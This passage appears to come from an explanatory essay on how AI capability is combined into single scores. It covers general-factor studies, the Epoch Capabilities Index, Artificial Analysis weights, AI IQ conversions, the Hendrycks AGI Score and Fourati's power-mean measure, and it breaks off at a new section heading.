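Ilić and Gignac looked for a similar factor in language models. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They compared the models' scores on 12 tests of mathematics, common sense, reading and specialist knowledge.

The average correlation between the tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. Both figures were higher than in people. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on the factor (a correlation of 0.54), with most of the improvement occurring below about 10 billion parameters.

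The tests may explain part of the difference from people. Many had hundreds of questions, which reduces random noise and raises correlations, but the average correlation among the six shortest was still 0.63. The tests also covered a narrower range of abilities than a full IQ test, with nothing on spatial ability. But the verbal parts of the Wechsler test are similarly narrow, and their correlations in people are only 0.55 to 0.60.

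The common factor may also partly reflect developers' funding, much as Sühr and colleagues suggest about computing power, because richer developers can train larger models on more and better data. Model size has a correlation of 0.54 with the general factor, so it accounts for only about 29% of the variation, but size doesn't capture differences in data and training methods.

Ilić and Gignac call what they found "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to complete new tasks, and they leave open whether the models were showing that or "achievement", meaning expertise acquired in training.

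Gignac has also proposed, with Eva Szodorai, that "AGI" should refer to the pattern of positive correlations rather than to a level of ability. This is consistent with how psychologists use "general intelligence", since people with low scores have it too. But finding a general factor then doesn't show whether AI has reached the human level, because a group of weak models can have a strong general factor. Half of the models in the sample had no more than about 7 billion parameters, and the average score was 49% on tests that were mostly multiple choice.

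### More than one dimension

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, analyses the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 individual questions from 16 benchmarks, instead of using total scores. Without being given labels, the analysis found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identifies as safety and general reasoning. Repeated runs gave the same two.

This is only weak evidence against a single factor for ability. Ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a set of safety tests, and whether a model refuses a harmful request depends more on what its developers want than on how capable it is. Scores on the six reasoning benchmarks still varied mainly along one dimension.

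The study shows that a benchmark's name can be a poor guide to what it measures. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, were much more closely related to general reasoning than to safety. WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology, rewards models for refusing or failing to answer, so models with stronger reasoning tended to get lower scores. Including WMDP in an average meant to measure ability would penalise models for knowing more.

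### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most developed attempt to place models on one scale. It adapts item response theory (IRT), a family of models that psychologists use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which treats a whole benchmark roughly as IRT treats a question:

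score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how steeply scores rise as capability increases. When *C* = *D*, the expected score is 50%. If α is 1, the expected score is 73% when *C* is one unit above *D* and 88% when it is two units above.

The main advantage is that researchers can compare models that haven't taken the same tests. Here is an invented example in which α is always 1:

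| Model | Easy benchmark | Medium benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 50% | – |
| B | – | 73% | 27% |
| C | – | – | 50% |

1. Set the difficulty of the easy benchmark to 0. Model A scored 88% on it, so A's capability is 2.
2. A scored 50% on the medium benchmark, so its difficulty is also 2.
3. B scored 73% on the medium benchmark, so B's capability is 3.
4. B scored 27% on the hard benchmark, so its difficulty is 4.
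5. C scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so C's capability is 4.

C is therefore two units above A, although they have no benchmark in common. The formula also predicts that A would score 12% on the hard benchmark.

Real results never fit this neatly, so a program searches for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the scores together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values explained 81% of the variation in scores on average.

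Some of the errors followed a pattern. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model, and suggest that the companies developing these models may be optimising for different abilities.

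### Where the average person would be on the scale

The fitted scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D, and so the predictions, unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the published scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. If it had chosen 100 and 110 instead, GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 would be 118, and the index would contain the same information.

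Epoch AI says the absolute values of these scores are "meaningless by themselves". No point on the ECI scale is based on a norm sample of people, so a score of 100 doesn't represent average human ability. The numbers are easy to mistake for high IQ scores because they look similar, and Epoch AI itself compares the broad ability that the index is designed to capture with what an IQ test captures.

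Giving people the same benchmarks could place them at several different points on the scale. Suppose the average person scores 95% on the easy benchmark above and 1% on the hard one. The easy benchmark gives a capability of 2.9, about the same as model B's, while the hard one gives −0.6, well below all three models. This can happen because the benchmarks' difficulties are estimated from models' results, and what is hard for a model may be easy for a person. A single point for humans would make sense only if the benchmarks gave roughly the same capability, which is a form of the measurement invariance that nobody has shown for IQ tests.

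Ho and colleagues do connect their scale to people in another way, by relating it to METR's time horizons. On the paper's original scale, where GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, the formula is:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula predicts a time horizon of about three hours for GPT-5, compared with the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR measured. The formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, so the index does track something outside the benchmarks. But the human times come mainly from experts doing software tasks, so even a perfect conversion wouldn't show where the average adult belongs on the index.

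### How precise are the values?

Epoch AI publishes a range of uncertainty with each value. These are from mid-2026:

| Model | ECI | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | 156.4–165.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 158.3 | 154.6–165.9 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 147.3–156.3 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 129.3 | 127.0–133.3 |

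GPT-4o is clearly behind the others, but the order of the top four is uncertain. In June, ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken first place with 161, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro with 160. They have swapped places in the table above. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds results, so a model's score can change even if it hasn't been retested.

Lee reports that by September GPT-6 Astra was in first place with 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for some fields. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch AI found that the best overall score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, Astra's two-point overall lead is about seven weeks of progress.

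The distances between models are less reliable than their order. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a similar scale to track how fast the price of AI of a given quality is falling. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination hardly affected the order of the models (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.998). But it changed the spacing enough to move the estimated yearly price change by 0.49 log points, when the main estimate was a fall of 0.73. The spacing matters little for identifying the best model, but the estimated date when models crossed a fixed line depends on it.

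### Choosing the weights by hand

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, takes a simpler approach. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on tests, and the company's staff choose the tests and weights. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 in October. This version has nine evaluations, and knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the score.

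The choice of tests and their weights can change how models compare. On 3 September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same score, 61. The next day, Artificial Analysis added two tests of professional work, removed a science test that the best models had nearly mastered, and gave more weight to private questions. Astra then scored four points higher than Sol, although neither model had changed.

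Version 5 made a bigger difference to models with open weights, meaning those whose parameters anyone can download. In the version before it, the best of these was 3 points behind the leader, and now it was 12 points behind. (The new figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer hadn't yet released the weights.)

Four of the evaluations in version 5 show how this happens. These are the scores of the top two models in October:

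| Evaluation | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 46% | 42% |
| HLE-Diamond (academic questions) | 68% | 64% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 59% | 63% |
| CritPt v2 (physics) | 61% | 72% |

Astra leads by 60.3 to 58.5 with equal weights, but Opus leads by 57.6 to 55.9 with weights of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%. The right weights depend on what you want the model for. On the full index, Opus led by 58 to 57.

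Artificial Analysis has good reasons to keep changing the tests. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a report on version 4, explains that the company replaced three tests in part because the best models were scoring 90% or more on some of them, which left little room to tell the models apart. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists 14 retired evaluations. But old and new scores can't be compared directly. The top score fell from 66 at the start of September to 58 in late October because the tests had become harder. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 5 points higher than its predecessor and was second to Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

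The ECI handles new tests better because it estimates their difficulty and puts old and new models on the same scale, but it still depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI chooses to include. If most of them were about mathematics, the "general" scale would mostly measure mathematics. Artificial Analysis at least publishes its weights, so anyone who disagrees with them can calculate a different average.

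### Broader tests give less stable rankings

Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt found a general trade-off behind this in 2024. They compared a benchmark made up of several tasks to an election, with the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. The more the tasks disagreed about which models were best, the more the combined ranking shifted after changes that shouldn't matter.

One such alteration is adding models that have no chance of winning. Suppose an index ranks models by their average place on three tasks. Model A beats model B on two tasks and B beats A on the third, so A leads with places of 1, 1 and 2 against B's 2, 2 and 1. Now add two more models that lose to both A and B on the first two tasks but finish between them on the third. A's places become 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2. B's are still 2, 2 and 1, an average of 1.67, so B now leads even though neither A nor B has changed.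 If A had beaten B on all three tasks, adding other models could not have put B in front.

Averaging models' scores instead of their ranks prevents this reversal, as long as each model's score doesn't depend on which other models are tested. The ranking can still change if someone alters the tasks or rescales their scores, and this too is more likely when the tasks rank the models differently.

Measuring AGI requires a wide range of tests, but models with uneven abilities will rank differently on them, so the combined result depends more on the method used to combine the scores. A narrow set of similar tests would give a more stable ranking but would measure generality less well.

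### AI IQ

Neither index compares models with the average person. The website AI IQ, which the entrepreneur Ryan Shea launched in 2026, tries to do so by converting benchmark results to an estimated human IQ. Maxim Lott instead gives models a test written for people. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* reports that the site groups 12 benchmarks into four kinds of reasoning, including abstract, mathematical and programming reasoning. In May, AI IQ placed more than 50 models on a bell curve, with the best clustered at the top. It also scores emotional intelligence and cost efficiency.

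The difficult step is deciding which IQ a benchmark score corresponds to. The publisher of a human test does this by giving the test to a norm sample. For a benchmark of advanced mathematics, the designer of a scale would have to either test a large representative group of people, most of whom would get almost everything wrong, or estimate how they would score. Suppose the designer believes that one person in 44 could solve half the problems. A model that solves half then gets an IQ of 130. If the true figure is one person in 1,000, the same result corresponds to an IQ of 146, so the wrong estimate has lowered the model's IQ by 16 points.

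*AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale* reports that the site acknowledges limitations and calls the human IQ scale a metaphor. The article adds that the breadth of the ranking process "invites doubt". A position on a human bell curve implies that a model is more intelligent than a given percentage of people, and a metaphor can't support that claim. The scale is harmless as a metaphor, though, and a single familiar number may well help a business choose between models.

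### Averaging IQ scores

Even with perfect conversions for each test, the average of several IQ scores isn't itself an IQ score. To be well above average on one test is fairly common, but to be that far above average across ten tests is rarer, because most people's strengths are partly offset by weaknesses. The averages are therefore less spread out than the scores. If *n* scores each have a standard deviation of 15 and every pair has a correlation of *r*, then:

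standard deviation of the average = 15 × √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

If ten abilities have correlations of 0.5, about the human figure, and each is scored with a standard deviation of 15, their average has a standard deviation of 15 × √0.55 ≈ 11.1. Someone whose ten scores average 115 is therefore 15 / 11.1 ≈ 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to an IQ of about 120 and the 91st percentile. A score of 115 on a single test is only at the 84th percentile. Below the mean, the average overstates IQ, so an average of 85 corresponds to an IQ of about 80.

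Publishers of IQ tests avoid the problem by calculating separate norms for the combined score. Anyone who averages a model's IQ-scaled scores, or applies the IQ scale to an average of ten abilities like the one Hendrycks and colleagues calculate, needs to make the same correction.

The corrected figure still means less for a model than for a person. If each score compares the model with people properly, the figure shows how many people have a lower average on the same ten tests. For a person, it also helps to predict other abilities. If all the tests correlate with one another at 0.5, someone who averages 115 on ten of them would be expected to score about 114 on an eleventh. That prediction relies on correlations between people's abilities, and nobody has shown that they hold for models. Ilić and Gignac's correlations show how models compare with one another on text-based tests, so they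 can't establish how a model's strengths and weaknesses compare with a person's.

GPT-4o's results on the Wechsler test show how wrong it can be to predict a model's score on one ability from its score on another. It scored 141 on the verbal section but 58 on perceptual reasoning. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two, we would expect a person with the same verbal score to get about 120 on perceptual reasoning.

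## The AGI Score: averaging ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues also combine ten abilities into one number, but their AGI Score is a percentage rather than an IQ. Each ability is worth 10 points, which a model earns by passing tasks from a fixed list. A model that passes every task scores 100%, which they define as AGI. In October 2025 they gave GPT-4 (released in 2023) 27% and GPT-5 (released in 2025) 57%.

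### Where the ten abilities come from

The list is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which sorts human mental abilities into three levels. The g factor, or general ability, is at the top. Below it are broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning and working memory, and at the bottom are dozens of narrow ones, such as remembering which name goes with which face. Psychologists arrived at this structure through factor analysis of more than a century of test results. If people who do well on one memory task tend to do better on others than their general ability would predict, those tasks probably draw on the same broad ability. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), nearly all major IQ tests have come to be based on CHC theory over the past three decades.

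*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) counts about 16 broad abilities in CHC theory. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted these into ten. They merged some, such as processing speed and reaction speed, and left out touch and movement because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. Kevin McGrew, who wrote several of the main papers on CHC theory, is one of the 33 authors on the Hendrycks paper.

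People who claim that a system is AGI can usually pick tasks that suit it. Starting from CHC theory limits this choice, because psychologists had worked out most of the list of abilities long before chatbots existed.

### How a model earns points

Each ability consists of narrower tasks, each worth a fixed number of points. Some tasks have a pass mark. For example, a model gets one point for science if it would earn the top grade in one Advanced Placement science subject (exams for American high-school students), and two points if it would do so in at least two. For other tasks, the grader must make a judgment, such as whether a synthetic voice sounds natural.

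| Ability (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Everything from spelling to essays and long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
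| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, and not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
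| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues defined the score by tasks rather than by particular datasets, so that testers can always use the best tests available. But graders may disagree. GPT-5 apparently got both points for natural-sounding speech but missed the one for holding a conversation without long delays or interruptions, so a more lenient grader would have given it 58%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and expect people to publish their own estimates and readers to decide whether the grading was reasonable.

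### Reasoning and memory storage in detail

These are the parts of on-the-spot reasoning:

| Part | Points | What a model has to do | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | Reach 86%, the human level, on a set of logic puzzles in words | 0 | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | Solve matrix puzzles described in words (2 points) and shown as pictures (2 points) | 0 | 2 |
| Theory of mind | 2 | Match people on two tests about what others know and believe | 0 | 2 |
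| Planning | 1 | Reach 90% on two planning benchmarks | 0 | 1 |
| Adaptation | 1 | Make fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | 0 | 0 |

In the card-sorting test, the test-taker has to work out the sorting rule from feedback that says only "right" or "wrong", and the rule changes without warning.

For each kind of matrix puzzle, a model gets no points if it scores below the human median, one point from the 50th percentile and two from the 90th. The 90th percentile corresponds to an IQ of about 119, so scores of 120 and 151 get the same number of points. Matrix puzzles contribute at most 4 of the 100 points, and creativity tests contribute even less. Listing uses for a pencil, a task almost identical to the Alternative Uses Task, is one of the sample questions for a single point under memory retrieval. The tests behind most headlines about AI beating the average person therefore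 make up about a twentieth of the AGI Score.

Long-term memory storage has three parts:

- **Associative memory (4 points)** includes putting names to faces, following a user's preferences without a reminder, and carrying out a procedure the user taught earlier.
- **Meaningful memory (3 points)** covers the gist of stories, films and past conversations. In one task the model reads a new 3,000-word story and later answers questions about the plot and characters.
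- **Verbatim memory (3 points)** requires exact recall of things like a phone number, a list of words or a diagram.

The questions come in a new session, usually after the model has had "48 hours' worth of experiences", and without tools such as internet search. Within a single conversation, a model can use any earlier text that fits in its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so asking for the phone number there would only test working memory. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on all three parts.

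### Who would score 100%?

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd describes a score of 100% as the human level. Most readers would understand the score that way, but most people would score below 100%.

The six tasks for producing ideas and words quickly and the ten speed tasks are worth one point each, and the standard for all of them is a typical or average well-educated adult. If half of well-educated adults meet that standard on each task, the whole group will average 8 of these 16 points, so its average total can't be higher than 92 even if everyone passes everything else.

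Some of them would fail other parts of the test. Full marks in mathematics require competition-level algebra and geometry, as well as multivariable calculus. One memory task requires recalling at least 90% of a list of 10 to 20 words after two days, but Reynolds suggests that after one day people might retain about 85% of what they learn.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested abilities, not just anyone with a degree. That is a legitimate standard, but they don't give a total score for people, so it's hard to judge how far GPT-5 was from an ordinary educated adult. If that adult would score 80%, GPT-5 was 23 points behind them, rather than the 43 points that separated it from a perfect score.

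Some arguments that AGI is already here also use a looser version of the standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on *many* cognitive tasks. Based on evidence from 2024 and 2025, it found that the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. The claim failed under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, who use the same adult for comparison but require success across the whole list of abilities.

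### Changing the weights

As percentages of the points available for each ability, GPT-5's results average:

(90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 10 = 57

The answer changes if we choose or weight the abilities differently:

| Choice | Calculation | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|
| All ten abilities, equally weighted | 570 / 10 | 57% |
| Only the first four (knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning) | 360 / 4 | 90% |
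| Leave out speed | 540 / 9 | 60% |
| Count memory storage twice | 570 / 11 | 52% |
| Merge memory storage and retrieval into one ability | 550 / 9 | 61% |

The first four abilities are close to what most text benchmarks measure, which helps explain why GPT-5 could look nearly human-level on those benchmarks but only a little over halfway to human level on this one. The last row shows that even equal weighting depends on how someone divides the mind into abilities. Reynolds treats storage and retrieval as two halves of one CHC ability, but counting them separately gives long-term memory a fifth of the total.

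Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally because they don't know which matter most in a machine, and they say that other weights could be reasonable. They didn't give reasoning more weight because, although tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict people's performance on other mental tests well, this may not be true of AI.

Reynolds argues that equal weights aren't neutral, because they imply that all ten abilities matter equally. A slow system can still learn and reason given enough time, but a system that can't retain anything can't build on its experience. Reynolds suggests weights based mainly on how closely each ability relates to g in people, including 14% for reasoning, 7% for memory storage and 6% for speed.

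With those weights, GPT-5 would score about 64%. This is odd, because the case for unequal weights began with the importance of memory storage, yet a model without it now loses 7 points instead of 10. Reynolds calls the weights illustrative and wants laboratories to publish both scores, treating a difference of more than 10 points as a warning that the model's abilities are uneven. GPT-5's difference is only 7 points, so this check would miss its unevenness, even though its scores on the ten abilities range from 0 to 100.

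Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that no set of weights can show a profile like that in one number. A system with an AGI Score of 90% but 0% on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do, so they recommend publishing all ten results along with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* goes further and replaces the plain average.

### Capability contortions

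A model can sometimes use one ability to cover for the lack of another. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and give two examples:

- **Long context instead of memory.** A user can paste an entire codebase or months of notes into each new conversation. The model then seems to remember the project, but it is reading everything again each time. This is expensive, and it stops working when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience.
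- **Search instead of reliable recall.** Software can look up relevant documents and add them to the prompt, which reduces the number of made-up facts. It doesn't make the model's own recall any more reliable, and it doesn't give the model a memory of its own experiences.

Nobody thinks people are less intelligent for using notebooks and search engines, and Agüera y Arcas sees a model's use of other software in the same way. Musser writes that language models can use other modules to make up for their weaknesses, which makes language a route to ever-broader abilities.

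Reynolds proposes distinguishing a useful aid from a contortion by weakening the aid, then removing it, and measuring how far the score falls. In an invented example, two systems both score 80% on a retrieval test. The first depends on text stored in its context window, and its score falls to 45% with less context and 20% with none. The second uses a document search, and its score falls to 70% when some of the documents are corrupted and 65% without the search. The second system has a real ability that the search improves, while the first system's score came mostly from the stored text.

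Reynolds treats a score drop of more than 30 points as a sign of a contortion. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra's retained reasoning on ARC-AGI-3 counts as a contortion, because ARC Prize measured a 36-point drop without it at maximum reasoning effort. But the human players also remembered their earlier reasoning, and we wouldn't call human memory a contortion. The method only works after someone has decided which parts belong to the system and which are aids.

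### Are human abilities the right list for a machine?

CHC theory is based on differences between people. Factor analysis finds an ability when people vary in it and this variation affects several of their test scores. If everyone had the same amount of an ability, it wouldn't produce any correlations, and psychologists would have no reason to list it. But a machine might lack that ability completely, so a list that is complete for comparing people with each other may have gaps when we use it to compare people with machines.

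Hendrycks and colleagues partly deal with this by adding tasks. They match most parts of the score to a named CHC ability, but not theory of mind, planning, adaptation or avoiding made-up facts. These additions make the test better suited to AI, but they also mean the list is based on the team's own judgment as well as a century of research on people.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) compares the CHC abilities with what an AI agent needs to work independently, and finds no direct match for social coordination or for acting through a body. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the body deliberately. They reply that the score covers social skills in several places: empathy under common sense, reading facial expressions under visual processing, and theory of mind under reasoning. However, the objection about social coordination seems right, because those tasks test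 whether a model understands people, and a model could pass them all and still be bad at negotiating or working in a team.

Some of the tasks also let a model copy the answer from its prompt, as the Wechsler memory test does. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, but this is probably weaker evidence about their memory than it would be about a person's. The memory storage tasks are less open to copying because they test the model in a new session, without the original text.

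### Pass marks

Many of the tasks are scored all or nothing, which can hide progress. A model gets the 4 points for not making up facts only if its error rate on a set of short factual questions, answered without search, is below 5%. Cutting the rate from 40% to 6% would earn no points, and a further cut to 4% would earn all 4.

Visual reasoning is similar. A model must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks to earn its 2 points, and one of the five is reading clocks. A model that scored 95% on the other four and 79% on clocks would get zero. This is plausible, because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI models can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't reliably tell the time.

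Pass marks stop a model from building up a high total by being mediocre at everything. A model that got 57% of the questions right on every test would fail nearly all of them and have an AGI Score close to zero. GPT-5's 57% means that it passed tasks worth 57 points, not that it was 57% as intelligent as a person or did each task 57% as well. Publishing the raw results next to the points would keep the benefit of pass marks and show when a model was close to passing.

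### What would a 2026 model score?

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the newest models had no official score. Results on other tests allow a rough estimate.

The clearest improvement is in reasoning. GPT-5 lost 2 points on matrix puzzles and 1 on adaptation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 136 on Maxim Lott's offline test, from both words and pictures, which is well above the 90th percentile needed for full marks. Hendrycks and colleagues use their own private matrix puzzles, but the result would very likely carry over.

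They also relate the adaptation task to ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize scored GPT-5.5 at 0.43% on that benchmark, but a few months later Astra beat the human baseline on most levels. Astra would still have to take the card-sorting test to earn the point, but it would probably pass. If it gets full marks for reasoning and is no worse than GPT-5 at anything else, its AGI Score is at least 60%.

The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 don't raise this estimate, because GPT-5 already had 10 out of 10 for mathematics. A model that helps prove the Riemann hypothesis gets the same mark as one that can do undergraduate calculus. This cap makes sense for a test of whether a system matches an educated adult, since it prevents superhuman mathematics from making up for a lack of memory. It also means the AGI Score can rise slowly while AI becomes much more capable. Hendrycks and colleagues say the score doesn't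 directly predict how much work AI can automate.

Speed is harder to estimate. OpenAI reports that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. But this doesn't show whether either model is as fast as a person. The AGI Score compares a model with an adult on much smaller tasks, such as closing browser tabs one by one.

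Memory storage still seems to be Astra's main weakness. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the model, says that it invents its own notation during a task but discards it afterwards, so it can't build on that notation in later tasks. If Astra still scores zero on memory storage, its total can't be above 90%. The available evidence therefore puts the total between about 60% and 90%, a range too wide to show how much of the gap has closed since GPT-5.

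In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, partly because of memory, and that prediction looks correct. But the 10 points for memory storage may soon depend on the grader as much as on the model. If a developer gives a model a file of notes that it can read and update in every session, the model could recall a phone number or a user's preferences from last week, and would pass several of the tasks. The rules ban external tools, but it is unclear from them whether such a file is a tool or part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably not count it, since they say that looking things up in a database is no substitute for an integrated memory. A grader who cares only about what the whole system can do might give the model most of the points.

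## Averages, minimums and cut-offs

GPT-5's AGI Score of 57% is the average of ten results, including a zero for long-term memory storage. An average is a compensatory rule, which means that strength in one ability can offset weakness in another. A conjunctive rule requires a minimum score on every ability. Driving licences often work this way. An applicant has to pass both a theory test and a road test, and full marks in theory don't make up for failing the road test. GPT-5's zero for memory storage means it fails under a conjunctive rule with any minimum above zero.

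### From the average to the minimum

The power mean connects these two kinds of rule. For *n* positive scores, it is:

M(p) = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent *p* controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. When *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is 1 divided by the average of the scores' reciprocals. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, but as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. As *p* goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

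Suppose one system scores 50 and 50 on two abilities, and another scores 90 and 10:

| p | Name | Scores of 50 and 50 | Scores of 90 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | – | 50 | 40 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 50 | 30 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 50 | 18 |
| Minus infinity | Minimum | 50 | 10 |

The choice of *p* can change which model scores higher. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 23 reasoning tasks that uses a harmonic mean for its main score, because a model that excels at a few tasks can get a misleadingly good average. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had a higher average accuracy than every general-purpose model in the comparison. But it scored zero on two tasks, and two of the general-purpose models had a higher harmonic mean.

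### Fourati's measure

No value of *p* is obviously the right one for measuring AGI. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati of the Saudi university KAUST therefore takes the average of M(p) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1:

score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

This score is the average height of the curve M(p). A balanced system has a flat curve, so its score equals its arithmetic mean, while an uneven system loses points as *p* falls. Fourati stops at −1 because the score would otherwise depend too much on the weakest ability. With a pure minimum, the score would change only when that ability improved.

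These are the results for the two models that Hendrycks and colleagues graded:

| p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 | 0% | 0% |
| **Average from −1 to 1** | **7%** | **24%** |

(The starting figure for GPT-5 is 58% because Fourati used a slightly different set of ability scores.)

Fourati argues for penalising imbalance mainly because people's abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory, and because the weakest component of a complex engineered system often limits the whole. But GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, reading and writing despite scoring zero for memory storage, so that weakness didn't limit everything else. A weak component limits the tasks that use it. Poor memory storage is a serious handicap in a job that lasts for months but hardly matters in an algebra exam. The best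 value of *p* may therefore depend on what we want the system to do.

### What a zero does to the score

Zeros cause trouble once *p* is 0 or less. The geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so one zero makes the result zero, and the harmonic mean would have to divide by zero. Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of 0.000001, on a scale where a perfect score is 1. (The paper's formula uses scores from 0 to 100, but its 16% for GPT-5 only comes out if the floor applies to scores from 0 to 1. With the other scale it would be about 10%.)

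The floor is supposed to represent the smallest amount of an ability that a test could detect. Nothing in GPT-5's results determines how small that is, yet the answer depends on it. Here is the calculation with the ten scores Hendrycks and colleagues published, which average 57%:

| Floor, where 1 is a perfect score | Geometric mean | Average from p = −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 22% |
| 0.000001 | 15% | 23% |
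| 0.01 | 39% | 36% |

Raising the floor tenfold multiplies the geometric mean by the tenth root of 10, or about 1.26. Going from 0.000001 to 0.01 takes four such steps, which together multiply the geometric mean by about 2.5.

Fourati's average is less sensitive to the floor when the floor is tiny, and removing the floor lowers it by less than 2 points. But a small real improvement can raise it a lot. If GPT-5 earned 1 of the 10 points for memory storage rather than none, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 58%, but Fourati's average would rise from 23% to 48%. If it instead earned the 3 points it lacks in reasoning, the arithmetic mean would rise to 60% and Fourati's average only to 24%.

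Fourati considers it a strength that improving the weakest ability brings disproportionate gains, and illustrates this with an imaginary "GPT-6?" that scores 30% on memory storage. With the published scores, that change would raise the average to 54%, and about four fifths of the gain would come from the first of the three points added for memory storage. It seems implausible that remembering one kind of thing between sessions would more than double a system's general intelligence. If graders disagreed about whether a file of notes counts as memory, their decision could change the average by 25 percentage points.

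The number of abilities on the list matters too. Fourati treats the 24% as an upper bound because each of the ten scores is an average that can include a zero. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning, for example, includes a zero for adaptation, and a weighted geometric mean of its five parts is 19%. For hearing, vision and speed, the geometric means are close to zero.

If we divided the test into its smallest tasks, a strict rule would fail everyone, because each person would score zero on at least one task and that zero would bring their overall score near zero. Strict rules therefore depend even more than averages on how we divide up the mind.

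### The test on 17 benchmarks

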